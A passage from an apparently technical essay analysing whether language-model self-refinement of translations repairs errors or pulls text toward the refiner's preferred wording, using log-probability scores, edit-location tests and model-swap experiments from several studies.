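This is within the range that Tan and colleagues found across languages. A refiner could correct every error in a draft and still produce a result close to theirs, as long as most of the words it changed weren't errors. If half of the changed words had been errors, the AUC would have been about 0.55, well above the highest value for any language pair. The test is therefore decent evidence that most of the changed words weren't wrong, but little evidence of how many errors get fixed. Even the first conclusion assumes that DeepSeek-V3's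 probabilities reveal its errors about as well as Aya23's do, which nobody has checked.

### Neighbouring words and missing words

The 18 other changes in that calculation may have been necessary, because fixing an error can force changes to the words around it. The comparison marks those words as changed too, though the model may have been confident in them. An AUC near 0.5 could therefore result from a few repairs that each forced many nearby changes, or from a few repairs among many stylistic changes.

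The test also misses repairs that only insert words. In "She put the coat and went out", the natural correction is to add "on" after "coat". Every word of the draft survives, so a comparison that labels the draft's words shows no change. The same happens when a refiner restores an omitted word, such as the missing "archaeological" in the Hongshan translation. The coat sentence also shows that low confidence can fall next to a mistake. A model that reads from left to right would give a low probability to "and", the word after the missing "on", because "She put the coat" could still continue correctly.

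### A difficulty for the projection account

The result counts against the simplest version of projection about as much as it counts against repair, although Tan and colleagues present it as support for projection. If refinement pulled a text toward probable wording one word at a time, the edits should fall on improbable words, and the AUC should be clearly above 0.5.

One reply is that the draft already contained the model's preferred wording, because DeepSeek-V3, with randomness switched off, wrote the most probable token at each step. A low probability in such a draft means that other tokens were nearly as probable as the one chosen. Replacing the chosen token with one of them would put a less probable token in its place. Judged word by word, a model therefore can't make its own draft more probable by revising it, unless its probabilities change when it is given the finished text and an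 instruction to improve it.

Refinement may still make longer stretches of text more probable, because the most probable first word does not always begin the most probable phrase. Suppose a model opens a sentence with "It" at a probability of 0.6 or "Only" at 0.4. After "It", the most probable next word is "was" at 0.3. After "Only", it is "then" at 0.9. A model that always takes the most probable next token writes "It was", which has a probability of 0.18, while "Only then" has a probability of 0.36. Switching to "Only then" doubles the probability of the text but removes "It", the more probable opening word. If refinement works on phrases or sentences in this way, edits can make the text more probable without falling on improbable words.

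A second reply is that the test used the wrong probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the draft with the source text in its context, so the recorded figures measure how probable each word was as a translation, not how probable it was as English or German alone. The two can differ a good deal for literal translations. A model may assign high probability to the over-literal "gain more quality of life" because it follows the German so closely. Changing it to "improve the quality of life" would replace high-probability words and also make the English more probable.

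Both replies are reasonable, but they defend the account by giving up a prediction that seemed to follow from it. Researchers could test the second reply by calculating the probability of each draft word without the source and checking whether that predicts the edits. Tan and colleagues calculated source-free probabilities only for whole documents.

Human drafts are useful here because the model didn't choose their wording. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), language models post-edited human translations and were slightly more likely to revise freely worded segments than literal ones. If literal wording is usually more probable given the source, this suggests that the models tend to change improbable text. The relationship is weak, though (a correlation of about −0.10 for Qwen3-8B), and the models' revisions mostly made segments less literal,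 which is hard to reconcile with a pull toward wording that is probable given the source.

### Comparing edits with marked errors

A more direct test would ignore confidence and compare how often the refiner changes words in a draft that annotators have marked as wrong with how often it changes the other words. A refiner that repairs errors should change most of the marked words and few others. If it changed both at the same rate, its edits would be unrelated to the errors.

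Tan and colleagues could have used their translators' error markings to check whether the edits fall on wrong words, but they report only the resulting scores, not how the marked errors overlap with the edits.

Raunak, Sharaf and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing*, carried out half of the test. They had GPT-4 edit translations by 14 systems from a 2022 competition, each containing at least one error that human annotators had marked as major, and counted how many of the marked passages it changed. On average, GPT-4 changed 61% for English into German, 71% for Chinese into English and 53% for English into Russian. The share ranged from 41% for the best English–Russian system to 81% for the weakest Chinese–English system.

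For comparison, *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports how often people changed wrong passages in machine translations of specialised texts. Translators changed 227 of 358, or 63%, and experts in language technology changed 81%. GPT-4's figures are similar to the translators', so leaving a third of the errors unchanged does not by itself distinguish a refiner from a human editor.

However, Raunak and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 changed correct words, so we cannot tell from the share of marked errors it changed whether it targeted errors better than chance. A refiner that rewrote everything would change 100% of them. When GPT-4 listed its proposed improvements before revising, its edits to a different set of Chinese–English translations amounted to about 22% of the words. If it had picked 22% of the words at random, it would have changed at least one word in 53%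 of three-word errors and 71% of five-word errors, which is the range that Raunak and colleagues found. Real edits come in clusters, and random clusters would touch fewer errors than this, so GPT-4 may well have done better than chance. The published figures also count any change to a marked passage, whether or not it fixed the error.

Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, counted both doubtful and wrong words, but for a different kind of refiner. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on human corrections of English–Sinhala translations. They then compared its revisions of drafts from other translation systems with human post-editors' revisions of the same drafts. The table gives the share of tokens in each category.

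| Text | Both kept the draft | Only the human changed it | Only the model changed it | Both made the same change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 64.5% | 29.0% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| News | 87.0% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Poor drafts | 29.4% | 36.9% | 28.4% | 5.3% |

In all three sets, the model's unnecessary edits outnumbered its correct ones by between two and five to one. By contrast, about a quarter of the translators' changes in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* were to text that was already correct. In the news translations, the model was still more likely to make a needed correction than to change a token the human had kept. It made the human's correction on 18% of the tokens that needed one and changed only 4% of the others. For literature, the pattern reversed, with shares of 4% and 7%.

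These counts underrate the model's editing. A correction that used different words from the human's fits none of the four categories. Since the categories account for all the tokens, Wijesiri and colleagues probably counted such corrections as unnecessary edits. This affects the poor drafts most, because they had the most to rewrite. In a sample of the literary texts, about half of the human edits were purely stylistic, so many of the edits that the model "missed" would not have corrected errors.

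The study also measured the model's confidence while revising. In the literary texts, the average probability was 0.95 both for tokens that the model rightly copied and for tokens that it copied but should have changed. It was 0.81 for correct edits and 0.80 for unnecessary ones. Wijesiri and colleagues also tested penalties for departing from the draft. A uniform penalty brought the revisions closer to the human versions than one that weakened where the model was confident. For the poor drafts, the distance from the human version fell from 56.9 edits per 100 words without a penalty to 55.2 with the uniform penalty, but was 57.0 with the confidence-based one. Confidence therefore did not help identify which edits to allow, at least in a small model trained on inconsistent corrections.

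Larger models differ in how selectively they edit. *LangMark* (2025) measured whether models revised the same segments that human post-editors had revised. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught more of these segments than GPT-4o, which missed many, but it also changed more segments that needed no revision. A larger share of GPT-4o's revisions were warranted, and its revisions scored better overall. All the models in the study made fewer edits than the human editors, so language models don't always rewrite heavily. How much they rewrite probably depends on the prompt and the material.

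The study closest to self-refinement is a small pilot, *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024). A language model translated texts and was then told to correct its terminology mistakes. When it had to find the mistakes itself, it treated its translations as correct and did not act on the instruction. When the prompt included human markings of the wrong terms and similar examples, the model made twice as many edits to the marked tokens, and human evaluators judged nearly 70% of its edits correct.

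## Does refinement make the text more probable to the refiner?

DeepSeek-V3's edits do not concentrate on the words it generated with low confidence, but they could still make the whole text more probable. Tan and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 score complete translations before and after it refined them. The revision is slightly more probable than the draft when the model scores them without seeing the source, but clearly less probable when it sees the source.

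### The two scores before and after refinement

The target-text score and the source-conditioned score are both averages per token:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y), \qquad s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole source document, $y$ is the whole translation and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. Tan and colleagues refined translations by segment, by paragraph and by document, and subtracted the draft's score from the revision's after each of four rounds.

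| Unit refined | Tokens changed after round 4 | Target-text score, round 1 | Target-text score, round 4 | Source-conditioned score, round 1 | Source-conditioned score, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 29.6% | +0.041 | +0.057 | −0.151 | −0.175 |
| Paragraph | 8.6% | +0.035 | +0.039 | −0.051 | −0.057 |
| Document | 1.6% | +0.004 | +0.007 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, four rounds of segment-level refinement made the typical token about 6% more probable as plain text (+0.057, a factor of $e^{0.057} \approx 1.06$) and about 16% less probable as a translation of the source (−0.175, a factor of about 0.84). When DeepSeek-V3 refined whole documents, it changed few words and both scores barely moved. Most of the change came in the first round.

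The source-conditioned score falls in all twelve combinations of round and unit, and for segments it falls three times as much as the other score rises, although Tan and colleagues describe its changes as "smaller and often negative".

The projection account does not specify whether refinement pulls a text toward wording that is probable in the target language or wording that is probable given the source. For DeepSeek-V3, the scores suggest that the pull is toward wording that is probable in the target language. They also fit one of the replies to the edit-location test, that the model replaces words that were probable as a translation with words that are more probable as ordinary prose.

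### What the gap between the scores measures

The two scores can be combined using Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a translation given its source to the probability of the source given its translation:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Taking logarithms, moving $\log p(y)$ to the left and dividing by the length of the translation gives

$$s(y \mid x) - s(y) = \frac{\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)}{|y|}$$

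The right-hand side is the amount by which the translation raises the model's log-probability of the source, divided by the number of tokens in the translation. It measures the average information per token about the source and would be about zero for an unrelated text.

After four rounds of segment-level refinement, each token of the revision carries 0.232 nats less information about the source (−0.175 − 0.057 = −0.232). A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is about a third of a bit per token. The loss is 0.096 nats per token for paragraphs and 0.008 for whole documents.

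A constructed example shows how one edit can move both scores in these directions. Suppose the German is *Sie schlürfte den Tee* and the draft is "She slurped the tea". The word "slurped" might have a probability of 0.001 without the source and 0.5 with it. The refiner changes it to "drank", which omits the slurping and has a probability of 0.02 without the source and 0.1 with it. The new word is 20 times as probable as the old one without the source, but a fifth as probable with it. The source makes "slurped" 500 times more probable but "drank" only 5 times more probable, so the edit loses $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, of information about the source.

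Reading the fall of 0.232 as a loss of information in the whole document assumes that the draft and the revision are equally long. A longer revision can carry the same total information but less per token. If the draft carries 2 nats per token, which is a guess because Tan and colleagues published only changes in the scores, a revision with the same total information would have to be about 13% longer to produce this fall. Their length check does not rule this out, because it only confirmed that every translation was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as its source. But 13% would be a large average increase for sentence-by-sentence polishing, so length probably explains only part of the fall.

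### Does less information mean lower accuracy?

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, measure the accuracy of a translation $y$ of a source $x$ by $p(x \mid y)$ and its fluency by $p(y)$. If a translation preserves everything in the source, a model should be able to recover the source from it, and if it follows the norms of the target language, it should be probable on its own. On this reading, DeepSeek-V3's revisions became more fluent and less accurate.

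One of their examples shows why the second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Human annotators marked errors in several German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book," and Lim and colleagues converted the marks into scores out of 25. The log-probabilities come from NLLB-200, a translation model.

| Translation | Human accuracy | Human fluency | Log-probability of the source given the translation | Log-probability of the translation alone | Log-probability of the translation given the source |
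|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches.* | 23.0 | 25.0 | −10.8 | −56.0 | −10.3 |
| *Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt.* | 24.3 | 24.7 | −6.1 | −64.0 | −12.1 |
| *Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus.* | 25.0 | 23.0 | −6.4 | −70.0 | −14.8 |
| *Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet.* | 24.2 | 25.0 | −17.3 | −43.5 | −7.3 |

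The translation with *gab* ("gave") reads well but is less exact than those that use the German for "issued". The one with *stellte ... aus* is exact but uses a past tense typical of formal writing. These sentences fit the theory's predictions.

The translation *Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet*, roughly "I have refunded you the book", has almost the same human accuracy score as the version with *ausgestellt* (24.2 against 24.3), but it makes the English source 11 nats less probable. This is probably because someone translating it back into English would write "I refunded you" rather than "I issued you a refund". If a refiner replaced the *ausgestellt* version with this one, the information about the source would fall sharply, while accuracy would hardly change and fluency would improve a little.

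So $p(x \mid y)$ reflects how well a translation preserves both the meaning and the wording of the source. Changing the over-literal "gain more quality of life" to "improve the quality of life" would probably lower it too, because the new version makes it harder to guess that the German verb was *gewinnen*. Lim and colleagues found that $p(x \mid y)$ predicted human accuracy ratings no better than $p(y \mid x)$ did. Since accuracy ratings barely changed after DeepSeek-V3's revisions, much of the lost information was probably about wording.

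The same table shows whether a model's own scores obey Bayes' rule. All four translations have the same source, so the three log-probabilities in each row should imply the same value of $\log p(x)$. The implied values range from −53.5 to −61.7, so the model's estimates for the two directions of translation are not exactly consistent. The same may be true of DeepSeek-V3. The fall of 0.232 is therefore safer to read as a drop in how much seeing the source helps the model predict the translation. It may not match the result of asking DeepSeek-V3 to translate back.

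### Why accuracy and fluency can rise together and still trade off

Lim and colleagues also explain why a gain in $p(y)$ tends to come with a loss in $p(x \mid y)$. A translator chooses among a small set of good translations, which all have nearly the highest possible $p(y \mid x)$. For a fixed source,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) - \log p(x)$$

and $\log p(x)$ is constant. If the left-hand side is also roughly constant, then $\log p(x \mid y)$ and $\log p(y)$ have a constant sum, and one can rise only if the other falls by the same amount.

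Lim and colleagues show that this is compatible with the common finding that accurate translations are also fluent. Accuracy and fluency rise together across a whole dataset, but among different translations of the same sentence, one tends to fall as the other rises. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds across a whole dataset reverses within the groups that make it up.

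Their data covered 399 source segments translated by people in translation-process studies, 1,079 translated by learners and 11,219 translated by machines. Across each collection, $\log p(x \mid y)$ and $\log p(y)$ correlated positively, at between 0.63 and 0.69, but among translations of a single segment the correlation was usually negative. Human ratings of the machine translations followed the same pattern. Accuracy and fluency had a correlation of 0.39 overall, but mostly negative correlations within segments.

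Length explains much of the positive correlation. The short refund sentence has log-probabilities of about −43 to −70 for the translation alone and −6 to −18 for the source given the translation. For a much longer passage about a charity in Ghana, the ranges are −498 to −848 and −46 to −121. Pooling the two produces a strong positive correlation because both log-probabilities are lower for the long passage.

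Length can also exaggerate the trade-off within a segment. The paper includes twelve translations of the charity passage, three of which leave out its last sentence. These three have the highest $p(y)$, largely because they are shorter, and the lowest $p(x \mid y)$, largely because they contain nothing that would help predict the missing sentence. Tan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by dividing by length.

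Evaluating refinement means comparing two translations of the same document, so the relevant relationship is the one within a single source. But a trade-off of this kind explains only part of DeepSeek-V3's result. If $p(y \mid x)$ had stayed constant, a gain of 0.057 in the target-text score would have reduced information about the source by 0.057 nats. The actual loss was 0.232 nats, about four times as much. With whole documents, the gain (0.007) and the loss (0.008) were nearly equal, as the trade-off predicts.

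### The proof that accuracy and naturalness conflict

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the candidates are equally probable. It treats naturalness as a property of a system rather than of a sentence. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the system's outputs over all sources, and let $R$ be the distribution of text that people write in the target language. The system is perfectly natural if no observer can tell $Q$ and $R$ apart. Otherwise, its naturalness is $N = -D(Q, R)$, where $D$ is a statistical distance.

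If a translation system is perfectly accurate by some measure, its output distribution depends on that measure and on the source texts. The distribution $R$ should depend on neither, since what sounds natural in English does not change with the language someone translates from. The two distributions could match only by coincidence, so a perfectly accurate system is almost never perfectly natural.

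The paper's example is *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but drops the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

The paper also proves that the curve of best attainable accuracy, $A(N)$, is concave when $D$ is convex in its first argument. If a third system picks at random between two systems on the curve for each text, its accuracy is the average of theirs and its naturalness is at least their average. The curve therefore lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, so each further equal gain in naturalness lowers the best attainable accuracy by at least as much as the last.

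The researchers traced such a curve by having Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence. They scored each translation's accuracy with standard metrics and its naturalness by its average log-probability under another model, Gemma 2. They then selected the best translation under many weightings of the two scores. Accuracy fell as naturalness rose, and the curve had the predicted shape.

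The results of the accuracy-only prompt suggest that DeepSeek-V3's drafts were probably below the curve, so the theorem does not show that the model had to lose information.

The paper also gives a reason to be careful with the target-text score. Over many texts, the average of $-\log p(y)$ approaches

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q)$$

where $P$ is the scoring model's distribution, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the system's output is from it, and $H(Q)$ is the entropy, or variety, of the output. A system can improve its score by writing more like $P$ or by writing with less variety. One that produced the same very probable sentence every time would score better than any novelist. The rise of 0.057 could therefore reflect more natural prose, blander prose or both.

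### The draft already sits near a peak

The fall in the source-conditioned score has a simpler explanation than drift away from the source. DeepSeek-V3 took the most probable next token at every step, so its drafts are probably near a local maximum of $p(y \mid x)$, where almost any change lowers the probability.

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the same property to recognise machine-written text. The method makes small changes to a passage by having a second model fill in blanked-out words, then measures how far the passage's log-probability falls on average. According to *Applying Ensemble Methods to Model-Agnostic Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024), which builds on the method, the fall is larger for text the scoring model wrote than for text people wrote. Refinement also rewrites a passage that the scoring model wrote, so we should expect a lower $s(y \mid x)$ whether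 the edits are good or bad.

The size of the fall supports this explanation. For segments, the source-conditioned score falls by about 0.59 nats per changed token (the change in score divided by the share of tokens changed). This figure is almost the same after each of the four rounds, so the loss grows roughly in proportion to the amount of editing. For paragraphs, the figure is about 0.66. A loss of 0.59 corresponds to replacing a token with one a little over half as probable, such as a first choice at 0.5 with a second choice at 0.28. This calculation is rough because an edit also changes the probabilities of the unchanged words after it.

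Whole-document refinement is an exception, losing only about 0.06 nats per changed token. Those few edits may have been choices between wordings of nearly equal probability, or corrections that were also probable under the model given the source. The published change of −0.001 is too heavily rounded to support a firmer conclusion.

The gain in the target-text score is harder to dismiss. The model did not choose the draft's words to maximise $p(y)$, so the edits could have raised or lowered this score, and random changes would have lowered it. The edits evidently favour wording that is more probable in the target language.

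### Repairs change the scores too

A gain in the target-text score could still come from repair, since correcting "did not arrived" or a clumsy phrase also makes the sentence more probable as English.

When a model refines its own draft, correcting a mistranslation doesn't necessarily raise $s(y \mid x)$, because the mistranslation was already probable under the model given the source. For example, if DeepSeek-V3 mistranslates an idiom, it may assign the wrong translation a higher probability than the right one. Correcting the error would then lower $s(y \mid x)$.

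Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) provide a partial comparison with human corrections in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*. They used Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, to score machine translations and human post-edits of them, leaving out pairs that the editors had not changed. The average source-conditioned score rose from −0.565 for the drafts to −0.516 for the post-edits on the English–German test set, and from −1.260 to −1.099 for English–Russian.

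So human editing raised the score that DeepSeek-V3's refinement lowered. The comparison is unfair, though, because other systems wrote the drafts. The drafts were therefore not near a peak of Tower-Base's probabilities, which left room for edits to raise the score. The Russian figures are also weak evidence, because Tower-Base often translated its instructions instead of the source when asked to translate into Russian.

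The individual pairs are more informative than the averages. Tower-Base gave the post-edit a higher score than the draft in only 57.8% of the German test pairs and 59.5% of the Russian ones. Berger and colleagues also scored the larger sets they later used for training, where the shares were 55.1% and 51.9%. Professional corrections failed to raise the source-conditioned score in more than 40% of pairs in every set, even though the scoring model had not written the drafts. A fall in this score is therefore weak evidence of whether an edit corrected an error.

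### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Tan and colleagues published these scores for one model, without margins of error or a comparison with human edits. Several more measurements would make the result much easier to interpret.

The most useful comparison would be with human post-edits of the same DeepSeek-V3 drafts, scored by DeepSeek-V3. If post-editing also lowers the source-conditioned score by about 0.6 nats per changed token, the fall comes from the starting draft and not from the refiner. If refinement raises the target-text score by more per changed token than post-editing does, that would support projection. Existing post-edits of other systems' output would not be suitable because, as *StalePO* points out, post-edits stay tied to the vocabulary and sentence structure of the draft being corrected.

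Having DeepSeek-V3 translate each document again, with some randomness and without seeing the first draft, would show how much of the change comes from refinement. These translations would also differ from the first draft in many words and would probably have a lower $s(y \mid x)$. If their target-text scores exceeded the first draft's by as much as the revisions' scores do, the gain would not come from refinement. Tan and colleagues already have suitable drafts, since they sampled and refined 16 for each document. Because sampling does not always take the most probable token, those drafts should start further below the peak in $s(y \mid x)$. If refinement lowered their source-conditioned scores too, the starting point would be a less convincing explanation for the drop.

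Scoring the same texts with other models would test whether the pull is toward the refiner's own phrasing or toward fluent language in general. A larger rise in the target-text score under DeepSeek-V3 than under Qwen and Gemma would suggest a pull toward DeepSeek-V3's own phrasing. An equal rise under all three would suggest that the revisions have become more conventional. It could also reflect a pull toward the way language models write, because models trained on similar text assign high probability to many of the same phrasings.

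Scoring fiction by native authors would help test that last possibility. In the experiment with Gemma 2, 20,000 entries of German news text were more probable per token than the output of every translation system tested, so those systems could raise their scores by writing more like German journalists. Nobody has published the same comparison for literary prose scored by DeepSeek-V3. If native fiction scores higher than the revisions, refinement may be moving translations toward ordinary literary language, but if it scores lower than the drafts, refinement is making translations more predictable than human prose.

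## Does the result depend more on the draft or on the refiner?

DeepSeek-V3's refinement of its own drafts is a weak test of the projection account, because those drafts already consist of wording to which it assigns high probability. Having one model refine another's draft separates the two accounts better. A refiner that corrects errors should leave a good draft mostly unchanged and at worst miss its few mistakes, whereas one that pulls text toward its own phrasing should make the draft worse if that phrasing is worse. Tan and colleagues tested this with a strong and a weak model, and the weak model made the strong model's drafts much worse.

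### Swapping the models

The strong model was DeepSeek-V3 and the weak one was Qwen2.5-14B. Each translated the stories as whole documents, then refined both sets of drafts sentence by sentence with the general prompt. The scores come from the same automatic judge as before.

| Draft by | Refined by | Draft | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
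| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 85.7 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.8 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 65.1 | 66.1 |

DeepSeek-V3 raised the weak drafts' scores by about 18 points in one round and by more than 23 in three. Qwen2.5-14B lowered the strong drafts' scores by about 10 points in one round, and two more rounds hardly changed them. A 10-point drop means that Qwen2.5-14B added about ten more minor errors per 1,000 tokens than it removed, or the equivalent in major errors.

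Judging roughly from the four combinations of draft and refiner, the result depends more on the refiner for this pair of models. After one round, replacing the weak refiner with the strong one raises the score by 14.7 points on average, about twice the 7.5 points gained by replacing the weak draft with the strong one. After three rounds, the gains are 18.3 and 5.5 points, so the refiner's effect is more than three times as large.

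Tan and colleagues describe the results as two effects. The *ceiling effect* is that the refiner's strength limits the quality refinement can reach. The *anchor effect* is that the draft continues to influence the result. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-14B's revisions of the strong drafts still scored 9.4 points higher than its revisions of its own drafts. The model scores only 47.9 when it translates the stories from scratch one sentence at a time, so it clearly did not discard the strong drafts and start again.

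The draft has much less influence when the refiner is strong. The weaker drafts started 20.9 points below the stronger ones. Three rounds with Qwen2.5-14B left 45% of that gap, while three rounds with DeepSeek-V3 left only 7%, or 1.5 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that refinement cannot fully make up for a poor starting point. This is well supported for Qwen2.5-14B but doubtful for DeepSeek-V3, because 1.5 points is not much more than the automatic score's unexplained fluctuations. DeepSeek-V3's revisions of the weaker drafts also scored higher than its own unrefined translations (88.3 against 85.7).

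### Why would a weak refiner damage a good draft?

The improvement in the weak drafts is consistent with both error correction and a pull toward the model's own phrasing. Error correction alone would put a ceiling on quality, because a refiner can fix only the errors it recognises, and would keep the result anchored to the draft, because the errors it misses stay in the text. The damage to the strong drafts is more informative, because a refiner that changed only what was wrong could not add the equivalent of ten minor errors per 1,000 tokens to drafts that already had about fourteen.

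Causes other than a pull toward the refiner's own phrasing are possible. Qwen2.5-14B may have made careless mistakes, such as dropping half a sentence. Such mistakes should have harmed its own drafts too, which instead gained 0.3 points, although genuine repairs may have hidden the harm. Qwen2.5-14B may also have tried to repair errors and misjudged what was an error. This is almost impossible to distinguish from projection, because a model that mistakes unfamiliar wording for an error and replaces it with its own does exactly what projection predicts.

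Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found similar damage on tasks with clearer right answers. One model wrote a draft, a second criticised it, and a third, the refiner, revised it using the criticism. They varied the size of one model at a time, keeping the other two at the largest size. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 series (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) or Google's Gemma 3 series (1 to 27 billion). The table shows the gap between the best and worst results as the size of the draft writer or the refiner varies. The first four rows are in percentage points, and the last is on the scale of an automatic rating.

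| Task | Qwen3: draft writer | Qwen3: refiner | Gemma 3: draft writer | Gemma 3: refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 34.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 17.5 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 17.0 |
| Completing stories | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

The refiner mattered more than the draft on all five tasks for Qwen3, but on only two for Gemma 3, so the translation result does not hold generally. The comparison also depends on the size of the smallest model. A 0.6-billion-parameter model can hardly carry out some of these instructions, and a strong refiner can still fix a bad draft, while a bad revision is final.

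When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the drafts, refinement lowered the score in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size. The smallest refiner lowered it on every task. Yang and colleagues examined by hand 50 of the smallest refiner's failures where the largest refiner did better with the same draft and criticism. In 41 of them, the criticism was not misleading, but the small refiner spoiled correct parts of the draft while trying to apply it. In the other nine, it followed misleading criticism.

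The refiner had usable criticism in its prompt in those 41 cases, so failure to find errors cannot explain them. Taste cannot explain the logic puzzle cases either, because a correct answer became a wrong one. But a small model that loses track of a puzzle would make the same kind of error without any pull toward probable wording.

Better refiners do less harm. In *CriticGen* (2026), which had models revise answers to meet a rubric, Mistral-7B made the answer worse in 27% of cases and Qwen2.5-32B in only 4%. The translation swaps don't show whether a strong refiner would damage a draft better than its own, because Qwen2.5-14B received such drafts but DeepSeek-V3 never did. To test this, DeepSeek-V3 could be given a draft that it could not have written, such as a fine published translation. If it left the translation alone, the damage in the swap would look like a weakness of small models.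 If it made the translation worse, the projection account would have much stronger support.

### Sixteen drafts of the same story

Tan and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 write 16 different translations of each document, using some randomness, and then refine each one. The average overall score rose, mostly in the first one or two rounds, and the scores drew closer together. The narrowing was clearest for the overall score and fluency. The changes in accuracy scores were smaller and less consistent.

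They interpret this as a projection of varied drafts "toward a narrower, higher-quality region". But similar scores don't require similar texts. Two translations of a story can both score 89 and have few sentences in common.

Correcting errors would also narrow the spread of scores, since a bad draft has more errors to remove than a good one. Some narrowing would happen even if the refiner removed errors at random. When errors occur independently, the spread in their number is roughly proportional to the square root of the average number. DeepSeek-V3's refinement of its main drafts cut the penalty from 14.3 to 10.7 points per 1,000 tokens, which by this rule would shrink the spread by about 13%. Tan and colleagues show the narrowing only in a chart, so it is hard to tell how far it exceeds that figure.

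Refinement narrowed the differences in fluency between drafts but changed the differences in accuracy very little, which suggests that many mistranslations remained while the prose around them became smoother. If DeepSeek-V3 had in effect retranslated every document, the differences in accuracy should have narrowed too.

Comparing the drafts' wording would show whether refinement makes them converge, which the scores cannot show. If refinement pulls the 16 drafts toward one preferred version, the average edit distance between pairs should fall from round to round. If it repairs each draft separately, the drafts should stay about as different as before, except in passages that contained errors. Tan and colleagues have the texts needed for this comparison but did not publish one.

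### A simple model of pull and penalty

A small calculation illustrates how a pull toward probable wording can produce both effects. In this version of the earlier formula, the refiner picks the revision $y'$ with the highest $L(y') - \lambda\, d(y', y)$, where $L$ is the total log-probability of the text instead of the average and $d$ is the number of words changed. The refiner therefore makes a revision only if it raises $L$ by more than the penalty $\lambda$ per changed word. The table applies this rule to the sentences about the doctor, using invented log-probabilities.

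| Draft | $L$ | Possible revision | $L$ | Words changed | Gain per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not before evening did the doctor come. | −6 | Not until the evening did the doctor arrive. | −4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| The doctor did not arrived until the evening. | −12 | The doctor did not arrive until the evening. | −4 | 1 | 8 |
| The doctor arrived early in the evening. | −3.5 | The doctor did not arrive until the evening. | −4 | 4 | −0.13 |

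The first draft is correct but unusual. The refiner replaces it when the penalty is below 0.67 and keeps it when the penalty is higher. The grammatical error in the second draft is so improbable that the refiner corrects it at any penalty below 8. The refiner keeps the mistranslation in the third draft at every penalty, even zero, because it is more probable as English than the correct translation.

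With a penalty of 1, this refiner would fix bad grammar and change nothing else. With a penalty of 0.5, it would also rewrite good but unusual sentences, even though its pull toward its own phrasing is the same. The prompt for refining a single sentence may act like a lower penalty, which would help explain why DeepSeek-V3 rewrote so much more when refining single sentences than when refining whole documents.

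The swap results follow if $L$ comes from the refiner rather than the model that wrote the draft. Suppose DeepSeek-V3's draft contains an idiom to which Qwen2.5-14B assigns $L = −9$, and changing two words would turn it into a mistranslation to which Qwen2.5-14B assigns −5. Qwen2.5-14B then introduces the error if the penalty per changed word is below 2. Where its preference is weaker, it keeps the good wording, so the revision's quality falls between the two models' levels.

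The formula also makes two predictions about repeated refinement. The first is that a text can never return to an earlier version. Every change must raise the text's log-probability $L$ by enough to offset the penalty, and returning to an earlier version would lower $L$.

The second prediction is that refinement finishes in one round. Suppose the refiner turns $y_0$ into $y_1$ and would then prefer to turn $y_1$ into $y_2$. That means

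$$L(y_2) - \lambda\, d(y_2, y_1) > L(y_1)$$

Subtracting $\lambda\, d(y_1, y_0)$ from both sides gives

$$L(y_2) - \lambda\,[\,d(y_2, y_1) + d(y_1, y_0)\,] > L(y_1) - \lambda\, d(y_1, y_0)$$

Going directly from $y_0$ to $y_2$ takes no more changes than going through $y_1$, so the refiner would already have chosen $y_2$ over $y_1$ in the first round.

Real refiners come fairly close to this. DeepSeek-V3 had changed 25.4% of its draft after one round and 29.6% after four. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.5 refine abstracts with its default randomness, the average edit distance in round $t$, counting from zero, closely followed the curve

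$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\, e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

The amount of editing above the floor of 0.0070 shrank by about 60% each round. The formula is too simple to explain the later edits. A model does not compare all possible revisions, so it can miss a good one in the first round. The draft is also part of the prompt, so each new version changes how likely each possible next revision is.

### Paraphrasing in circles

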